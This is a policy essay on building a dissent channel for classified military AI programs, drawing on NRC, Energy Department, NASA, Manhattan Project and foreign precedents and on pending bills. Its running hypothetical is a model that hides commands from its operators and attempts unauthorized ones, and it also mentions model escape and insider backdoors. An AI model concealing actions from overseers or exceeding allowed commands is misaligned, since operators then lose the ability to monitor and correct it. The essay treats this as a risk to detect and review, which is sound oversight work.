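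The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) describes the steps for filing and reviewing a differing professional opinion. The person filing normally talks to her managers first. She then writes a filing that states the agency's position, her own, the likely consequences if the agency keeps its position, and how urgent the matter is. She can suggest experts for the review panel. A program manager has ten business days to screen the filing and may try to settle the dispute in an informal meeting. If that fails, a panel of specialists who did not work on the disputed issue reports to an office director or regional administrator, who must give her a decision with reasons and set dates for any follow-up.

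The goal for a decision is 135 business days, or about six months. An employee can appeal to the agency's top career official or, in some cases, to the commissioners. The goal for an appeal is another 77 business days, so the two stages can take nearly ten months even when both finish on time. Managers can act sooner if the filing suggests an immediate danger. Otherwise, the disputed position stays in force, and the employee must carry out work based on it even if she still disagrees.

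Contractors can file a differing professional opinion (DPO), and the agency can add money to their contract to pay for the time. They can't appeal or use the non-concurrence process. Someone who doesn't want the decision-maker to know who she is can ask a manager to file for her, but fully anonymous filings go through other channels. The directive also covers classified filings and states that using the program doesn't affect an employee's right to go to the inspector general, the Office of Special Counsel or Congress.

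Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff filed no more than about 25 non-concurrences in any year from 2007 to 2019, judging by an agency chart. The small number is weak evidence of how well the process works, because it is meant for disputes that ordinary conversation has failed to settle. The agency produced a study of fear of reprisal in 2018 and revised its Differing Professional Opinion (DPO) directive partly in response.

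Michael Peck used both procedures. He was the NRC's senior inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, and he argued that the plant's owner had not shown, as its license required, that the plant could withstand earthquakes from newly studied faults. In 2013, he filed a DPO calling for the plant to shut down until the owner did so. The review panel disagreed with him, and the agency rejected his appeal in 2014, shortly after the Associated Press published his opinion. Peck received written reasons, but when he later claimed reprisal, the commission's immunity kept the courts from deciding whether it had punished him.

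Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC researcher, had more success, but it took about a decade. In the early 1990s, he began objecting to rules that let plants keep running with certain cracks in their steam generator tubes, thin pipes that help contain radioactive water. In 2001, a panel of the agency's reactor safety advisers did not accept his whole case but agreed that several of his concerns needed more research, which the staff then added to its work plan.

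In May 2025, President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its regulations and to decide applications for new reactors faster, within 18 months. A ten-month dispute would take up more than half of an 18-month review, so managers will be tempted to shorten the dispute process, and staff may hesitate to start it. In June 2025, former NRC commissioners, managers and staff met to discuss the agency's culture, and the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) lists improving differing professional opinions (DPOs) and concurrence as one of the meeting's four topics.

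### The Energy Department's version

The Energy Department's Order 442.2, first issued in 2011, covers technical disagreements about the environment, safety and health. It applies to both the nuclear weapons laboratories and civilian sites. Contractors' employees can use its process, so in this respect it suits the evaluator better than the State Department's channel. An official outside the dissenter's line of management receives the filing, a panel with relevant expertise studies it, and a senior manager decides.

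Filing an opinion doesn't stop the work. A separate rule, 10 CFR Part 851, lets contractors' workers refuse a task or stop work when they reasonably believe it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Neither procedure would suit an AI deployment that might cause harm in three months, because the danger wouldn't be imminent enough for workers to stop work under the rule, and the department's opinion process is slow.

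The Hanford site in Washington state shows how a contractor's schedule can override dissent. In 2010, Walter Tamosaitis, an engineering manager for the contractor URS, presented a list of unresolved technical problems at a plant meant to treat radioactive waste. Within days, he lost his post on the project, and he spent months in a basement office with little to do. In 2012, the Department of Energy stopped work on parts of the plant because of technical problems, including some he had raised. URS paid him $4.1 million in 2015 to settle his lawsuit, without admitting wrongdoing. The department already had a differing professional opinion (DPO) process in 2010, but that process didn't control how URS treated him.

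Since 2025, the department has been cutting and rewriting its internal safety orders. Before relying on Order 442.2, laboratory staff should check that it still applies to their contract.

### NASA after the Columbia accident

When the space shuttle *Columbia* launched in January 2003, a piece of foam struck its wing. Engineers asked for satellite images of the damage, but managers did not pursue them. Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, wrote an email warning how serious the danger might be, but never sent it because he didn't want to go over his superiors' heads. The shuttle broke apart on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

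NASA's project management rules now let a team member agree with a decision, disagree but support it, or disagree and file a formal dissent. The dissenter and the manager then jointly write down the facts they agree on and each side's reasoning and recommendation. They present this document to the next level of management, and the dispute can continue up to the Administrator. Writing the document together makes it harder for the manager to misrepresent the objection but may intimidate a junior engineer.

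NASA expects to resolve a dissent before acting on the disputed decision whenever possible. A project manager may proceed before then, but must tell the next level up that the project is proceeding at risk. NASA also has engineering, safety and medical officials who don't depend on the project's budget and can take up the objection, so the dissenter doesn't have to argue alone.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer and its safety chief both opposed launching the shuttle *Discovery* because more foam might come loose. Administrator Michael Griffin overruled them, reasoning that the crew could shelter at the space station if the shuttle was damaged. Neither man appealed, for the same reason. The flight was safe, but that doesn't prove the objection was wrong.

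Three years later, objections did delay a launch. Engineers preparing another *Discovery* flight could not explain why a fuel system valve had cracked on an earlier mission. At a review in February 2009 that lasted more than 13 hours, several said they were not ready to approve the launch. Managers postponed it, the engineers did more tests, and the shuttle flew in March. The engineers objected in a meeting rather than through formal dissents, and their objections worked partly because the people who had to approve the launch were in the room.

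In July 2025, nearly 300 current and former NASA employees signed the Voyager Declaration, a public letter of dissent to the agency's acting head about budget cuts and possible changes to the role of independent safety officials. Many signed anonymously for fear of reprisal. The same month, the Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 employees on leave for signing a similar letter. NASA's internal dissent procedure was still in its 2021 project management rules, which were due to expire in August 2026. NASA often extends such rules, but staff should check that it has extended or replaced these.

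### Dissent inside the Manhattan Project

None of these procedures existed in 1945, when scientists on the Manhattan Project tried to influence how the United States used the atomic bomb. Their attempts are the closest historical parallel to dissent inside a classified AI program, and surviving letters and memos show where each attempt stopped.

James Franck, a German-born physicist, joined the project's Chicago laboratory on the condition that, if the bomb was nearly ready and no other country had one, he could present his views on its use to someone at the highest level of government. Arthur Compton, who headed the laboratory's work, agreed. By the spring of 1945, the laboratory had finished most of its part of the project, and Franck chaired a committee of seven scientists on the bomb's political consequences.

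The committee finished its report on June 11. It warned that a surprise attack on Japan would destroy the trust needed for international control of nuclear weapons and start an arms race. It proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island first. Franck took the report to Washington to give to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Officials told him that Stimson was out of town, so he and Compton left it with Stimson's staff. Compton attached a letter pointing out that the report didn't consider the lives that using the bomb might save.

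On June 1, Stimson's advisory committee had recommended using the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. His staff now asked four senior scientists, including Compton and Robert Oppenheimer, whether a demonstration could end the war. On June 16, they answered that they saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use." It is unclear whether all four had read the Franck Report, and historians have found no evidence that Stimson read it.

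Leo Szilard, another member of Franck's committee, tried to reach the president directly. The White House sent him to James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, who was unimpressed. Szilard then wrote a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the surrender terms in detail and rejected them. The final version, dated July 17, had 70 signatures from Chicago, including his own.

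Compton persuaded Szilard to use official channels rather than try to go around the project again. Szilard gave Compton the petition on July 19 in a sealed envelope to protect the signers' names. Compton kept it until July 24, then sent it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols. Nichols passed it to General Leslie Groves, the project's military head, on July 25, the same day the Army issued the order to bomb Japan. Groves held the petition until August 1, then sent it to Stimson's office, which filed it. Truman was still abroad and never saw it. An official later explained that the question had already been settled, so forwarding the petition would have served no useful purpose.

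Compton also sent the results of a poll of 150 Chicago scientists. The most popular option, chosen by 46 percent, was a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender. Compton took this as support for using the bomb, although some who chose that option may have meant something much milder. Before a dissent channel reports how many people object, its staff should check that respondents understood the question in the same way.

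Secrecy affected both attempts. Szilard sent the petition to Edward Teller at Los Alamos, and Teller consulted Oppenheimer, who opposed circulating it. Most scientists there never had the chance to sign. The Chicago scientists knew the bomb's physics but not the invasion plans or what intercepted messages revealed about Japan's leaders, so officials could easily dismiss their political judgment. When Szilard tried to publish the petition after Japan surrendered, the Army classified it and warned him of legal consequences. Most of the Franck Report was public by May 1946, but the petition did not become public for more than a decade.

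This wartime case shows how ordinary delays can defeat a dissent without anyone formally refusing it. Every official who handled the scientists' petition worked for the program it criticized, and none had a deadline or a duty to answer. But one case can't show that a better procedure would have changed Truman's mind. His senior advisers had discussed a demonstration and rejected it, and he might have read every page and made the same decision. The scientists were also challenging a policy, not reporting a technical fault.

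### Two foreign designs for secret work

Britain has had a staff counsellor for its intelligence agencies since 1987. The counsellor is a senior figure from outside the agencies. The first was Sir Philip Woodfield, a retired civil servant. Staff can consult the counsellor about "anxieties relating to the work of his or her service" that they could not resolve with their managers. The counsellor can see any document, speak to managers at every level and take a concern to the cabinet secretary, who heads the civil service. The counsellor reports to the prime minister at least once a year.

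An engineer worried about a model could use such a system without first deciding whether her concern involved a crime, a danger or a disagreement. She could also talk to someone with the right clearance, which American staff often can't do. But the counsellor can only advise, doesn't have to meet a public deadline and can't halt an operation. The government publishes little about how many people use the service or what happens to them. Britain's main whistleblower protection law also excludes intelligence staff.

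The counsellor's existence can count against someone who goes public. David Shayler, a former MI5 officer, gave secret documents to a newspaper in 1997. He argued that the law should let him plead the public interest, but in 2002 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, disagreed, partly because he could have gone to the counsellor or several other officials. That reasoning is fair if those officials would have acted, but the court had little evidence about how well the counsellor's role worked. In 2020, the Law Commission, the government's independent adviser on law reform, recommended both a public interest defence and an independent commissioner to hear concerns. Parliament adopted neither in the National Security Act 2023.

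Canada has a public interest defense in section 15 of the law formerly called the Security of Information Act. It applies to people permanently bound to secrecy, including intelligence staff. The person must have disclosed the information to reveal a crime that she reasonably believed an official had committed or was about to commit on duty. A judge then weighs the public interest in disclosure against the interest in secrecy, considering how serious the crime was, how much harm the disclosure could do and whether she revealed more than necessary.

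Before disclosing, the whistleblower must normally have gone to the head of her department or the deputy attorney general, then to the national security review agency, and received no response from either within a reasonable time. She can skip these steps only if disclosure is necessary to prevent death or grievous bodily harm.

The Canadian defense gives officials a strong reason to answer, because their silence may make a disclosure lawful. But it wouldn't help the evaluator if her model hid its actions from its operators and nobody had committed a crime. The law also doesn't say how long a "reasonable time" is, so she would have to guess, and she could go to prison if she guessed wrong. Courts have barely tested the defense. Cameron Ortis, a police intelligence official who in 2023 became the first person convicted at trial under the Act, argued instead that he had acted with authority.

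### Do these channels absorb dissent?

In 1968, James Thomson, who had worked on Asia policy at the State Department and the White House, described how officials had "domesticated" opponents of the Vietnam War. George Ball, a senior diplomat, regularly argued against escalation. His colleagues listened politely, felt they had heard the other side, and continued to escalate. On this view, a dissent channel mainly eases the dissenter's conscience and gives managers a record that they listened.

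The early history of the State Department's dissent channel supports Thomson. Berndt and Holzer report that the first instructions, in 1971, stressed keeping dissent inside the department, and that the chair of the Open Forum objected because nobody had to act on the dissent. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) argues that the Nixon administration misrepresented the channel to the public as a way to give diplomats more influence. Archer Blood, the US consul in Dhaka, tested the new openness in April 1971 by letting his staff send a dissent about the Pakistani military's killings in East Pakistan. Washington kept its policy and recalled Blood.

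NASA's postponed launch and Hopenfeld's research program are evidence on the other side. In both cases, more testing could help resolve the dispute, and someone had the authority to order it. The State Department's most famous dissents challenged policies that a president had already chosen. The evaluator's objection is closer to the first two cases if it reaches the program manager before deployment, and to the State Department dissents if the White House has already announced the system.

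The known successes may give too favorable a picture, because agencies like to publicize them. NASA turned the 2009 launch into a training case, but an engineer whose manager quietly ignored her may leave no public record. Counting how often dissents succeed wouldn't show how well the channels work either, since some objections are mistaken and a good manager should reject them. A fairer test would have qualified outsiders review a sample of rejected dissents after a few years to see whether the agency had answered the main argument and whether the predicted problem had occurred. None of the four agencies regularly publishes such a review.

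## Designing a dissent channel for a classified AI program

A designer can borrow much from the government's existing dissent procedures, but most are too slow for a model that may enter service within weeks. AI companies have also set up channels for disagreements about models, though several features of these channels don't work with classified information.

### What AI companies offer their own staff

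OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) separates AI safety concerns from misconduct. An employee can raise a safety concern if she believes in good faith that a model could harm customers or anyone else, even if nobody has broken a rule. The company's compliance team reviews the concern with subject experts and may send it to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or a committee of the board. The team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, so it can close a case without deciding whether those people were right.

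The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company insiders, considers OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy the most comprehensive such policy any frontier AI company has published. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) praises the policy's deadlines of two business days to acknowledge a report and 30 days to give an update. However, those deadlines apply only to reports of misconduct. People who raise safety concerns are told when the review has ended, but the policy sets no deadline for finishing it. AIWI also found no appeal process and no commitment to measure how well the system works.

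Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments* describes an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its services, a forum for suggesting safety improvements, and an anonymous channel for reporting suspected violations of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its models. Anthropic posted an updated policy for the anonymous channel in March 2026. Assessing an earlier version, AIWI noted that outside evaluators seemed able to use the channel, but only to report breaches of the scaling policy. A tester who thought the company had followed its rules but still built something dangerous would have to use the forum.

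OpenAI supplies models for the Pentagon's classified networks, so some of its staff may already have concerns that they cannot describe in the company's reporting system.

| Company feature | In a classified program |
|---|---|
| Broad definition of a safety concern | Works unchanged |
| Emergency route | Works if it runs on the classified network and cleared staff answer it |
| Anonymous web form | Can carry only a request for a secure meeting |
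| Review by the company's compliance team and experts | Works only if they have the clearance and the need to know |
| Escalation to a board committee | Directors may lack access, so a senior government official has to replace them |
| Advice from any outside lawyer or expert | Limited to people with the right access |
| Freedom to report to Congress without telling the company | Remains, but the recipient must be entitled to hear the secret |

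AIWI also runs Third Opinion, which lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions without revealing confidential details. Using it is risky for the evaluator, because even a general question about why a model hides commands from its operators could reveal classified information.

### Who may file

The State Department's dissent channel is open only to the department's own employees, whom it can protect and discipline directly. The same rule in a military AI program would exclude many of the people who know most about the model. Two proposals in Congress would cover more people. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), a House subcommittee drafted a Pentagon reporting program that would take protected disclosures from service members, civilians, contractors and subcontractors at any tier. Senator Adam Schiff's Human Authority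 in Lethal Operations (HALO) Act would require whistleblower procedures for personnel who develop, test, deploy, operate or use AI, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

The simplest rule is that anyone with access to the program may file a dissent. One risk at the Pentagon, which wants its suppliers to compete, is that an engineer from one company could use a dissent to delay a rival's model. She should have to disclose that interest, but it shouldn't disqualify her, since a competitor's engineer may be the first to recognize a real flaw.

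Company staff on loan to the government lose access to the evidence if the loan ends during a dispute, so they can't answer the reviewers' questions. The loan agreement should preserve their access to their own filing until they receive a decision. For a year after leaving, former staff should be able to file in a secure room about what they saw while they worked there.

### What they may file

The channel should accept any dispute that evidence about the system could help settle, including disputes about what the model can do, whether the tests were good enough, whether its safeguards work and whether it is ready for a particular use. Disputes about whether the military should carry out the mission at all should go elsewhere.

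A narrower channel like Anthropic's would be quicker to run, because reviewers could compare each filing with a written rule. But a tester would have to find a violation before anyone looked at her data. AIWI's *AI Whistleblowing Law Best Practice Guide* (2026) recommends that the law protect reports of dangers to public safety, health and national security. A dissent channel can set a lower threshold, since its purpose is to find out whether a danger exists.

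A filing should state the disputed claim, the evidence, what could go wrong, when an answer will stop being useful, and what result would change the filer's mind. Staff should be able to file against a draft decision, while it is still easy to change.

### Confidential or anonymous

OpenAI says it cannot see the metadata that might identify someone who uses its anonymous line. A classified program can't easily promise the same, because its security staff need to know who opened which file. In June 2026, Representative Ronny Jackson proposed voluntary guidance for military AI contractors on auditing, monitoring and anomaly detection (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The proposal is aimed at spies, but managers could use the same tools to see who had opened the dissent form.

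The Office of Senator Adam Schiff (2026) says the HALO Act would provide both anonymous and confidential reporting. Anonymity helps a worker who trusts nobody in the program, but reviewers will find it harder to question her, and she may struggle to prove that the report was hers if her company later punishes her. Confidential filing is the better default. The recipient knows her name but keeps it in a sealed record and doesn't give it to the manager she is challenging.

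Confidentiality doesn't help much when only four people ran the tests. A program could address this by requiring a private statement from every tester before each decision to put a model into service. Each tester would choose among NASA's three answers: agree, disagree but support the decision, or dissent. Opening the form wouldn't single anyone out, because everyone would have to open it, but staff may start ticking "agree" without thinking.

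### A recipient outside the program

The program manager's office would understand a dissent filing fastest, but it has a stake in the outcome. The contractor's compliance team depends on the manager's goodwill. An inspector general is independent but investigates misconduct, not technical disagreements.

For Pentagon programs, a better place is the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which reviews weapons tests independently of the people who buy the weapons. The HALO Act, as introduced in the U.S. Congress, would have the director run a central repository of incidents, failures and unintended behavior in autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The office would need more staff, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it to fewer than 50 people in 2025. An intelligence agency could use an official in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence.

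The choice of recipient also affects whether the law protects the filer. The government should designate the recipient under the 1989 Act and 50 U.S.C. 3234, and give that person formal oversight duties under each Pentagon contract so that 10 U.S.C. 4701 covers reports from contractors' employees. A filing that shows a violation or a substantial and specific danger would then have gone to a lawful recipient. Only the channel's own ban on reprisal would protect someone whose filing shows neither.

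### Reviewers with access before they need it

Security clearances can take months, so a reviewer whose vetting starts after a dispute begins will arrive too late. Representative Josh Gottheimer argued in November that outside testing organizations lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. A dissent channel would face the same shortages on a smaller scale.

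The program should give a pool of about 12 reviewers access before testing begins. Otherwise the program manager could keep them out by deciding they have no need to know. The Energy Department's laboratories and the Commerce Department's AI testing center are obvious places to find them. Engineers at rival suppliers may know more about the newest models, but they shouldn't judge a competitor's product or see its weights. The drawback of the pool is that 12 more people know about the program, even if nobody ever files a dissent.

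Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes rules on how the company selects outside reviewers and what access they get. A classified program should settle the same points in advance and in more detail. Its reviewers need the complete test logs, the exact version of the model, enough computing time to repeat the tests, and someone who can describe the mission. If they receive only the manager's summary, they can check his reasoning but have no way to verify the facts he relied on.

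### The clock in S. 5601

A pending Senate bill would set much faster deadlines than existing dissent procedures do. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on September 29, 2026. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), large AI contractors would have to notify the Pentagon within 72 hours of anything that presents an acute national security risk. The Defense Secretary would then have seven days to inform the armed services committees.

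The bill covers companies that have or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous three years, or use a model from a company that did. The evaluator's employer could qualify by adapting another company's model.

The notification system grew out of Senator Gillibrand's June proposal, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which gave contractors more time to report worrying model behavior than to report theft or tampering. In the House, Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would have companies report to the Commerce Department, according to PYMNTS.

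| Procedure | First step | Notice to Congress | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5601 (bill) | Contractor tells the Pentagon within 72 hours | Within 7 days | 10 days |
| Gillibrand's June bill | Contractor tells the Pentagon within 72 hours of discovering theft or tampering, or 7 days of discovering worrying model behavior | Within 7 days | 10 or 14 days |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (bill) | Company tells the Commerce Department within 7 days | Within 48 hours for the most serious threats | About 9 days |
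| ICWPA (in force) | Inspector general assesses an urgent concern within 14 days | Within 7 days | 21 days |

None of the three bills would start its deadline when an employee raises a concern. Under S. 5601, the company decides whether a risk is acute, and a company worried about losing its contract has reason to decide that it isn't. The incidents the bill names, such as espionage, theft and sabotage, mostly concern model security. A model that deceives its operators would be covered only if it fell under the bill's general wording about acute risks.

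Gillibrand's June bill is more explicit, since it lists "deceptive behavior" and "unauthorized autonomous action." But it covers such behavior only if nobody has already disclosed it to the department. The evaluator gave her report to the program manager, who is a department official, so her company could argue that it had nothing left to report, even though that manager dismissed the warning. Congress could fix this by specifying that disclosure to the program's own management doesn't count. It could also treat a cleared employee's written warning as the moment of discovery, which would require the company to decide within 72 hours whether to report, and to record its reasons.

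A dissent channel can adopt both time limits without waiting for the bill to pass. Seventy-two hours is enough for reviewers to take a first look at an urgent dispute, and seven days is enough to tell a committee that a senior official has overruled them. Three weeks is a reasonable limit for other disputes, since it leaves time to repeat a test and is far shorter than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of about six months.

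### Written reasons

The official who made the decision should answer the dissent in writing, because he knows why he made it. He should sign the answer and explain in it which of the filer's findings he accepts, why he rejects the others, what risk remains and what evidence would change his mind. If the filer appeals, someone else should decide the appeal.

Requiring written reasons takes up managers' time and creates a document that lawyers or a hostile committee may later read, so a manager might write as little as possible. Even so, it is harder to sign a statement that 14 hidden commands in 200 runs are acceptable than to say in a meeting that the tests were artificial. If the manager has a good answer, the filer may also learn something about the mission that resolves her concern.

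### When should work stop?

An automatic pause for every dissent would let any one person stop a program. With no pause at all, the answer may come after the model has already done the damage. A limited pause avoids the worst of both, and a program could adopt this rule:

> When the recipient accepts a filing as urgent, the system may not enter service for 72 hours. After hearing from the reviewers, the recipient may extend the hold once, by up to seven days. An official at the level of Under Secretary or above may lift the hold at any time by signing written reasons, which the department must send to the armed services committees within seven days.

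The text also has to cover missed deadlines. Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would give the government 30 days to review a powerful model before release, extendable once by 30 days, and would permit deployment if the government didn't finish in time. That protects a company from a slow agency, but in a dissent channel the late official may be the one who wants to deploy, so he would gain by waiting. The hold should end if the reviewers miss their deadline, but if the manager misses his, it should continue until he answers or an Under Secretary lifts it.

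Gillibrand's June bill would require an official of that rank to approve "high-consequence" military AI in writing before it enters service. The Pentagon would normally have to notify the armed services committees 15 days before first using a new category of such systems, with a summary of the testing and the system's limits. The notification should also include any unresolved dissent, so that both the approving official and the committees see it. Dissent could likewise go to the three senior officials who, under the HALO Act, would have to jointly verify certain autonomous weapons before the military used them.

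Training needs a different rule because a model in training isn't yet making decisions for troops, and engineers can usually stop a run and resume it from a saved copy. If the dispute is about how the finished model will behave, training can continue while the reviewers work. If it is about whether the model could escape its test environment or someone could steal its weights, the danger already exists, so the recipient should be able to cut off the model's network access and tools at once, and stop the run if that isn't enough.

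### The inspector general, Congress and a lawyer

Staff should always be able to go to an inspector general or Congress, whether or not they have filed a dissent. Whoever receives a dissent should tell the filer this in writing and explain which statute probably covers her. If the reviewers find signs of fraud or deleted data, the filer should be able to send the whole file to the inspector general without writing a new complaint.

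Staff of intelligence programs may soon have a clearer route to Congress. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* describes a provision that would give inspectors general seven calendar days to provide security guidance to a whistleblower who intends to contact the intelligence committees. This step had no deadline in the complaint about Director Gabbard. Inspectors general would also take over the job from the office that a whistleblower may be accusing. The provision isn't law, and it would not help the evaluator while an ordinary Pentagon office holds her contract.

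AIWI advises insiders to consult an independent lawyer before escalating a serious concern. To make that possible in a classified program, the department should clear a small panel of private lawyers in advance, pay them from a fund that the program doesn't control, and let a filer speak to one in a secure room within two working days. Government lawyers would be cheaper and already have clearances, but they represent the agency. The private lawyers would still depend on the government for their clearances, which might make some of them cautious.

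### Records

The record should show what each person knew and when. When someone files a dissent, the system should preserve the relevant logs, the model version and the current draft of the decision, with the date and time. The recipient's office should store this copy, because the program's managers could alter or delete one they controlled. The office should keep the copy for as long as the model is in use and for several years afterward, so that someone can check whether the predicted failure happened.

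All of this should stay on the classified system. The filer should get a receipt with a number and a date but no description of the dispute, so she can safely show it to a court or an uncleared lawyer.

### The evaluator's case, day by day

The illustrative timetable below assumes that the evaluator's customer is an ordinary Pentagon office that has adopted the rules above, and that the model will enter service on February 8, 2027.

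| Day | Date | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | January 11 | The evaluator files on the classified network. The system preserves her logs, and she gets a receipt and a list of cleared lawyers. |
| 1 | January 12 | The recipient accepts the filing. Four weeks remain, so it goes on the standard track. |
| 3 | January 14 | Three reviewers receive the logs, the model and computing time. |
| 11 | January 22 | The reviewers send their findings to the evaluator and the program manager. |
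| 15 | January 26 | The manager answers in writing. |
| 17 | January 28 | The evaluator accepts the answer or appeals. |
| 21 | February 1 | A senior official outside the program decides the appeal, a week before the model enters service. |

Suppose instead that a commander wants the model early and the manager moves the date up to Thursday, January 14. The evaluator files on Monday morning and asks for the urgent track. At 1 p.m., the recipient accepts the request and stops the deployment until 1 p.m. on Thursday.

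Two reviewers read the 14 logs on Tuesday, then run the model 60 more times under conditions closer to the mission. If the model hides commands in 7 percent of runs, as it did in her tests, they have about a 99 percent chance of seeing at least one hidden command. Sixty runs without a failure would be much weaker evidence of safety, because the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 5 percent. Lowering that limit to about 1 percent would take roughly 300 runs without a failure.

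They find three hidden commands. On Thursday morning, the recipient extends the hold to January 21. The manager still thinks the tests are artificial, but he proposes using a separate program to record every command the model sends and block any not on an approved list. The reviewers test this over the weekend. The model again tries to send commands that its instructions don't allow, and the program blocks and records each one.

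On January 20, six days late, the manager signs his reasons and puts the restricted model into service. The evaluator records that she still disagrees, because the list of approved commands will grow and someone may add a dangerous one. The manager agrees that the reviewers must test any additions.

An Under Secretary could have ended the hold on Thursday because troops needed the model at once. The armed services committees would then have received his reasons by January 21. They could not have undone the decision, but they would have known that he made it and that the reviewers had found a problem.

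### How such a channel fails

A channel can follow its written rules and still be useless. Its overseers should look for these signs:

| Failure | What overseers would see | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Staff don't use it | No filings in a year with several contested decisions | Interview staff privately and run a practice case |
| The challenged official controls the answer | The same person signs the decision, the answer and the ruling on appeal | Move appeals outside the program |
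| Managers work out who filed | Filers lose duties or access within months | Collect statements from every tester and review each change in a filer's duties |
| Reviewers can't get data | Reports rely on summaries, or access arrives just before the deadline | Extend the hold until the data arrives |
| The program records dissent too late | Filings carry later dates than the decisions they dispute | Refuse approval of any decision without the testers' statements |

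A year without filings is hard to interpret. The team may be small and good at settling arguments, or staff may have concerns they aren't filing. AIWI says it has evidence that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their companies' whistleblowing policies, and staff in a secret program have fewer ways to learn what happened to earlier filers. To help tell the two explanations apart, the recipient could ask a tester to file an invented dissent once a year and check whether the reviewers get the logs on time. This would test the procedure but wouldn't show whether staff trust it.

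A tester who discovers a new problem after a model enters service should still file a dissent. Late dissents are worrying when staff raised the problem before the decision to deploy the model but nobody wrote it down until afterward.

### Leaks, delay, tactics and spies

Every filing exposes secrets to more people. In the standard case above, the recipient, three reviewers, a lawyer and the senior official would all learn about the hidden commands. All would have clearances, and an engineer who gets a serious answer has less reason to go to a reporter. But the channel would also collect descriptions of the model's worst weaknesses in one place, making it a valuable target for foreign intelligence services. The recipient's office would need at least as much protection as the model's test records.

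Delay matters more in a war than in a test program. According to MeriTalk's *Democratic Lawmakers Introduce Bills To Curb Pentagon AI Use*, US forces were already using AI to process battlefield data in the conflict with Iran. Switching off a tool that troops rely on could get people killed, so the hold should apply only to new systems and major changes. For a system already in use, the recipient should recommend restrictions and leave the decision to the commander. Rivals such as China may not pause for any dissent, and the United States could occasionally lose an advantage during a hold of up to ten days. Most disputes would cause no delay, because the reviewers would finish before the planned date.

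Some people would use the channel tactically. They might file to delay a competitor's product, reopen a policy argument they had lost, or make a coming dismissal look like retaliation. The recipient can refuse to put a filing on the urgent track, combine repeated filings, and allow only one hold per decision unless new evidence appears. OpenAI's policy denies protection to anyone who knowingly raises a false concern, and a classified channel should do the same. It should not punish people for being wrong, because honest staff would then stop filing. Even with these rules, a skilled opponent could delay a decision by a few days, and the recipient will sometimes turn away a valid warning because it resembles an old complaint.

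Foreign infiltration is a more serious objection. In October, Banks warned the Pentagon that a malicious insider at an AI company could steal model weights or insert a backdoor into a military system, according to IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models*. He cited a former Google engineer convicted of economic espionage in January. A spy could file a plausible dissent to delay a useful system, or become a reviewer to learn its weaknesses. The channel should therefore give filers no new access and reviewers access only to the cases they handle. The channel might also help catch a saboteur, since a colleague who noticed a strange code change could report it there.

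Security staff must be able to investigate filers and reviewers, but a manager could prompt an investigation as revenge. Investigating anyone involved in a pending dissent should require approval from a security official outside the program, who should record whether the manager suggested the investigation. This requirement may slow the pursuit of a real spy by a few hours.

### What needs a statute

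The Defense Secretary or the head of an intelligence agency could create most of this channel with a directive that gives staff the right to file, appoints the recipient and reviewers, sets the deadlines, requires written reasons and authorizes holds. None of this requires action by Congress, because these officials already decide when their own systems enter service. But a successor could cancel the directive with another memo.

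The government also needs contract terms to cover contractors' staff. A clause could require the company to let its employees file during paid hours, preserve test logs, keep filers on the project while a dispute is open and refuse requests to punish them. Gillibrand's June bill would similarly use a contract clause to make companies report incidents. The clause would go into new contracts starting 30 days after enactment, and the Pentagon would have 90 days to add it to existing ones. But the customer enforces a contract clause, so if the program manager wants the evaluator gone, his department may not sue her company for removing her.

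The House subcommittee's draft shows how much the exact wording of a protection matters. It would protect anyone who reports in good faith from adverse contract action "on the basis of that report alone." If an official gave a second reason, such as a late delivery, the protection would not apply. It also concerns contracts, so it might protect the company without protecting the employee's job.

| Feature | Directive | Contract | Statute |
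|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers, deadlines, written reasons and holds | Enough | Needed for access to company systems | Prevents later cancellation |
| Filing by contractors' staff | Lets the government accept filings | Makes the company cooperate | Needed for a right they can enforce themselves |
| Cleared lawyers | Can provide access | Can cover paid time to consult them | Needed for a guaranteed right to one |
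| Notice to Congress when an official lifts a hold | Possible, but a successor can end it | No | Needed for a lasting duty |
| A recipient whom the secretary can't easily dismiss | No | No | Needed, and the courts may limit it |
| Binding remedies after reprisal | Limited | Limited | Needed |

A program that starts before Congress acts can still adopt everything in the first row. It should tell staff plainly which promises they could enforce in court and which depend on the officials who made them.
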